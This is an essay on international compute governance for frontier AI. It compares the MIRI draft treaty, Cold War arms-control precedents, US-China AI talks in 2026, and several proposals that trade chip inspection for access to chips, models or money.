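The MIRI draft in a way reverses the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has unequal obligations but a fairly broad board supervising its inspectors. The draft's main obligations would be nearly equal, but a much smaller group would have control. This might be acceptable for a ban that lasted a year or two, but Scher and colleagues think theirs might have to last for decades.

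### When the ban ends

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse. A globally monitored project might then cautiously develop more powerful AI.

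The draft treaty does not make any of these conditions legally binding. The Council would have to agree to lift the ban, and either power could refuse because it expected to lose the next race. A country that had become safer and more capable under the treaty, such as Japan or France, would have no vote.

If the two powers removed the limits, the race would restart with most of the compute and expertise still in the same countries. A single international project would avoid that race, but it would be the only legal developer of the most powerful AI, and its owners would have more monopoly power than any cartel. Other countries would want to settle who owned the project and who could use its models before they signed the treaty, because they would have much less to bargain with once their chips were under inspection.

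### What American and Soviet inspectors achieved

Two hostile powers have inspected each other before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all 2,692 of their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, more than two thirds of which were Soviet. Each country could station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. According to the MIRI draft, the inspectors could weigh vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. Inspecting a data centre from its gate would be harder, because a small box of chips matters more than a small box of missile parts.

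The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two governments told each other where the weapons were and shared flight data from missile tests. New START, which took effect in 2011, cut the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

These treaties worked well for a long time. Both countries gave up weapons, each could check that the other had done so, and the limits on access protected most of their military secrets. The treaties also made other countries safer. West Germans, for instance, no longer had Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at them.

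But other countries had no inspectors of their own under these treaties and saw only part of the data. West Germany was not a party to the INF Treaty, but promised to scrap 72 of its own missiles to help make it possible. European countries that hosted American missiles let Soviet inspectors in, but got no right to inspect Soviet bases in return.

The arrangement also depended on two governments continuing to cooperate. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it. China, which the treaty did not bind, had meanwhile built a large force of intermediate-range missiles. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. No third country could keep the inspections going. Under the MIRI draft, the Council's members would supply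 the agency's whole regular budget, so a dispute between them could leave every other member without inspectors. A reserve fund and a duty to keep inspecting during disputes would reduce this danger.

The missile treaties show that rivals can check each other's promises, but they limited only the two countries that made them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which American and Soviet diplomats drafted together, is a closer precedent for two powers writing rules for everyone. China's state press denounced it in 1968 as a fraud by the two superpowers, and other countries may soon make the same charge against China if it leads a compute treaty with the United States.

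### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Both announced these plans after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

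The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said beforehand that the dialogue would share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*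 (2026) also reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but other coverage does not seem to confirm it.

Neither government has announced any monitoring of compute, and their public commitments include no chip register, inspections or limit on training. Their dispute over chips also continues. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved issues, and the new American rules on rented compute took effect on the day the leaders met.

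MIRI expects governments to adopt its treaty in stages. In its suggested sequence, the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each begins tracking its own chips. They then open secure channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems and the hardware behind them, and give notice of large training runs. Finally, they negotiate limits that inspectors can check. The September channel covers a small part of the second stage. Advance notice of training runs would go further, but each government would also learn what the other's leading companies were about to build, and third countries would find out only if the two chose to tell them.

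## Proposals for an international agency that trades inspection for access

MIRI's draft treaty would send inspectors to a country without a frontier company but give it no vote. The country's main reward would be safety from a danger that others were creating. Under several other proposals, countries that accept inspection could also get chips, computing time, finished models or money.

### What a country could receive

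| Form of access | What the country could do with it | Could the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train and run its own models | Not easily, unless the chips have a remote lock, but they need replacing within a few years |
| Time in a shared data centre | Train its own models, if the operator accepts the job | Yes, at once |
| A finished model, used over the internet | Build products on it | Yes, at once |
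| A finished model, downloaded | Adapt it and run it on its own computers | Hardly ever |
| A share of revenue | Spend it on anything, but buy chips only if somebody will sell them | Only future payments |

Access to chips and shared data centres could let a newcomer produce large models. With the other forms of access it remains a customer, although its engineers can at least build on a downloaded model.

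Suppliers have a safety reason to prefer forms of access they can withdraw. O'Keefe (2024) warns in *Chips for Peace* that a country might collect chips and models, then leave the agreement and keep them. Suppliers also have a commercial and strategic reason. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". A Kenyan hospital may well prefer a good medical model to chips, so this isn't necessarily a bad offer, but it would keep Kenya dependent on the model's supplier.

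### An agency, a chip treaty and an allied project

Belfield combines four institutions:

1. **National rules.** A developer would notify its government before a training run above a threshold, initially about 10^26 FLOP, and submit a risk assessment. Regulators might later have to approve the run.
2. **An International AI Agency.** It would set common standards, monitor the largest data centres and, like the IAEA, also promote access to the technology.
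3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would refuse to export large quantities of the newest chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.
4. **An allied development project.** The United States, its allies and leading companies would share the cost of the largest training runs.

Belfield thinks the chip agreement needs only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to participate actively, and that a first chip registry could rely on reports from six companies. Because chips go out of date quickly, a country could not escape the agreement by stockpiling them. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies at first, without China, and concedes that critics may say the arrangement is as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

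The agreement would forbid chip sales to countries that fail inspection. Countries that pass would be eligible to buy chips, but no one would be obliged to sell to them. Belfield also leaves open who would vote in the agency and who would pay for it.

The allied project has clearer rules. Belfield considers giving each participant a vote, but expects the United States to reject this because the others could outvote it. More likely, the US government would make the decisions and its partners could object or leave. The arrangement is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners share the costs and the United States gets first access. Participating countries would use the finished AI models over the internet or license local organisations to run copies.

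### Could the agency stay neutral?

If the project went well, chip makers might sell their newest chips to it first, and eventually only to it for a time. Private developers could join the project or work on smaller models. Belfield acknowledges that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

The agency would then decide which countries could buy chips while its most powerful members ran a project that used the same chips. Each rejection would leave more chips for that project. Even if the inspectors were honest, the result would be unfair, because a country might pass every inspection and still find that the project had bought the year's supply. Nuclear exporters also sit on the IAEA's Board, but they do not jointly own a reactor programme with first claim on the world's fuel.

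Belfield argues in defence that rising costs will concentrate frontier AI anyway. If a training run costs tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, the alternatives are a few giant companies or a single government, and a project that answers to several democracies is probably better than either. The agency could also inspect the project to reassure China that it was hiding nothing.

That is a reasonable case for an allied project, but not for giving it exclusive rights to chips. Exclusive sales would badly damage the agency's neutrality. A project that bought chips on the same terms as everyone else would damage it much less, especially if countries outside the project held most of the seats on the agency's board.

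### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that international inspectors examine governments. An International AI Organization would certify that a country had adopted common standards and could enforce them. The country's own regulator would license large training runs, AI companies and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips, so foreign inspectors would seldom need to see a company's code. Ansari points out that a national regulator and a treaty inspectorate want different things from checks built into chips, so the two levels also need different tools.

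Aviation trades inspection for access in roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national regulators, not airlines, and cannot ground anyone. But the United States can bar a country's airlines if its regulator falls short of ICAO standards. ICAO also helps countries that fail its audits. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

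For AI, members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. This would reach much further than a chip embargo, because a car maker that designed its brakes with an uncertified model could lose its foreign customers even if it had never bought an advanced chip. But customs officers would struggle to tell which model had designed a brake, and a government could easily use the rule to protect its own car makers.

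In the strongest version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to earn its certificate. Violators would then be punished unless governments agreed to spare them, whereas governments usually have to agree before punishing anyone. However, if one very large market left, others might follow.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties fail to achieve their aims and that those with a trade component do better. But the clearest successes were treaties about trade and finance, so the review is weaker evidence that trade penalties would hold a safety agreement together.

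A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies instead of building its own regulator. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly argues for helping countries meet standards, since future rules may cut off places that govern AI badly. Outside monitoring is also more convincing. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his inspectors to lift inspectors, because a notice saying the owner had inspected the lift would reassure fewer people.

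Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for obtaining chips, because exporting governments also have political reasons for refusing a sale.

### Paying members to join

O'Keefe's plan would commit members to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undermining either effort, mainly by denying them chips and cloud computing. The shared benefits would compensate members for keeping the other two commitments. The countries that gained most from AI would contribute. Poorer members would help write the terms from the beginning, and could choose among subsidised models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training for their own experts, and cash.

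This is the most generous of the offers, but it has no formula for working out what each member is owed, so a member could not easily complain that it had received too little. Members that broke the rules could also face expulsion and lose access to both chips and models. This would do more harm to countries that had come to rely more on the shared models. O'Keefe wants procedures to restrain the strongest members but leaves open how members would vote, who would fund the organisation, and whether countries that are not democracies could join.

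### Quotas for chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) offers much less. It proposes a "pause button" that would prevent any training run above a critical threshold. Governments would limit how many advanced chips each manufacturer could make, coordinating through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". A Global AI Oversight Council under the G7, the OECD or the UN would classify buyers and decide how many chips each could have.

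They name OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and the American quota system for making controlled drugs among the inspirations for the production limits. The limits are meant to prevent a disaster, but cartels also limit production, and chip makers could profit from it. Suppose a limit cut yearly output from 10 million chips to 8 million, and the price rose from $30,000 to $40,000. The makers would earn $320 billion instead of $300 billion while manufacturing fewer chips. Governments could take most of this gain by auctioning the production permits and spend the money on members without frontier companies.

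### Open models and regional inspectors

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres and that 30 of them offer graphics chips. Other countries depend heavily on open-weight models, which anyone can download. If rich countries restrict these models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips and unmonitored providers.

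Gomes proposes building checks into new chips, starting with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered installations, and regularly report that they were following the rules. The rules would not limit what anyone could train. Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would check compliance and handle disputes, and development banks would help pay.

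The obvious objection is that users can remove an open model's safety limits. Gomes cites an experiment that did this with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. But the researchers did it both on an open model and through OpenAI's paid service, so closing models would not fully solve the problem. The second rule also creates some tension in the plan, because a model that runs only on registered installations is not open in the usual sense.

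### Who would vote and who would pay

| Design | Who votes | Who pays | What a compliant country gets | Can it demand this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Undecided | Undecided | Eligibility to buy the newest chips | No |
| Belfield's allied project | The United States decides | Participating governments and companies | Finished models, if it is a participant | Only what it negotiated before joining |
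| Trager and colleagues | A board of leading AI states, other states and independent experts | Undecided | A market for its AI products, help with monitoring, eligibility for chips | No right to chips |
| O'Keefe | Undecided | The countries that gain most from AI pay for the benefits | Models, computing capacity, training or cash | Members promise to share, but not how much |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | An international council | Mostly undecided | A quota of chips | No |
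| Gomes | Several parties must approve any enforcement; civil society has seats | Development banks and special funds | Open models and subsidised chips with built-in checks | No, but civil society groups could challenge decisions |

### A Brazilian company applies

Suppose that Brazil accepts inspection and one of its companies wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above a threshold of 10^26. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. The company therefore needs

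1.2 × 10^26 / 3.1 × 10^21 ≈ 39,000 H100s.

They would cost about $170 million to rent for 90 days at $2 an hour each, or $1.2 billion to buy at $30,000 each.

In the system that Trager and colleagues propose, a country such as Brazil passes a licensing law, and the international organisation checks that Brazil enforces it. A company in Brazil that wants to train a model above a compute threshold applies to Brazil's own regulator, describing its training method, data and hardware and assessing the risks. Their example of a threshold, from 2023, was 10^24 operations, but they expected regulators to adjust it. If the regulator is satisfied, the training run is legal, and no foreign government has a vote. The company can sell the finished model in every certified country.

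The company still needs the chips, which exporters cannot send to Brazil without an American licence. A certificate would help show that the chips would stay there, but the US government could still refuse the licence, and the company would have nowhere to appeal.

In Belfield's system, the agency inspects the company's data centre and also relies on Brazil's regulator. If Brazil passes, members may sell it the newest chips, and in the early years the company can probably buy some. Once the allied project has first claim on those chips, the company has to wait. It could train this model on older chips, but Belfield projects that the largest training runs could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, nearly 1,700 times as many as this model needs. Brazil is not among the allies Belfield lists for the project, so it would have no assured access to the project's models either.

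The company could become a producer under both systems, but only certification would give it a fair chance of competing near the frontier, and only if Washington agreed. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was more helpful in one way, because it published an allowance that the company could have planned around. Brazil had no say in its basic allowance, which was small. It would have been about 50,000 H100s over three years, and this project would have used nearly 80 per cent of it.

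### How well the protections have worked elsewhere

Nobody has tested any of the proposed protections on compute. Seats for weaker states, published criteria, scheduled reviews and exemptions for small producers have a fairly good record in other fields. Mixed voting and independent funding have worked where less was at stake, while appeals and expiry dates have failed in some important cases.

The best precedent for mixed voting is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A fund pays developing countries to comply, and its committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. An AI agency could likewise require majorities both of the countries with frontier companies and of those without. This would stop the countries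 with frontier companies from rewriting the rules alone, but it could not make them ship chips. Trager and colleagues note that requiring consensus instead tends to favour powerful states in practice.

The Montreal Protocol is also a precedent for regular reviews. Its members reassess their limits at least every four years and have tightened them repeatedly. For AI, the direction of the change matters as much as the schedule. Belfield wants the threshold to rise so that it keeps covering only the largest models. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower it whenever better algorithms achieved the same ability with less compute. A rising threshold would soon free the Brazilian company from special rules, while a falling one would keep it below the frontier permanently.

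Published criteria help countries that want to comply. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes the method it uses to assess countries, so a government can see what it has to fix. But criteria for a certificate protect a buyer only if exporters can't refuse that buyer for other reasons.

An exemption for small developers is easy to write, much as low-risk chemical plants already file only a short form. But the exemption stops helping a company once the company is large enough to compete. It also leaves a safety gap, because removing the safeguards from an existing model takes very little compute.

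Appeals are harder to protect. José Bustani won his case against the OPCW after he had lost his job. The World Trade Organization's respected appeals body became unable to hear new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. An AI tribunal would need judges whose appointment no single member could block, and the power to suspend a decision while it heard the appeal.

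Trager and colleagues cite research by Ranjit Lall, one of their co-authors, suggesting that organisations perform better when their permanent staff are independent of the members. Fees can support that independence. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets most of its income from people who apply for patents and trademarks, so it depends much less on governments. If AI chip sales were $300 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $300 million, more than twice what the nuclear test monitoring network costs. However, most of the money would come through a few American companies, which the US government could order to stop paying.

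Gomes recommends expiry dates for any rules built into chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's expiry date gave weaker members one chance to bargain, and they ended up with a permanent treaty. An expiry date is more useful if the weaker members know in advance what they will ask for and have enough votes to get it.

### What governments endorsed in November 2026

Three international initiatives appeared in November 2026, and none of them, as announced or reported, provides for inspecting compute.

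On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a register limited to the signatories would have missed much of the world's compute.

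Al Jazeera reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. That oversight could take many forms.

A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could eventually include inspections of data centres, or they could be limited to tests of finished models. The G20 includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa along with the United States and China, so countries without frontier companies will at least be able to ask what they would get in return for letting inspectors in.
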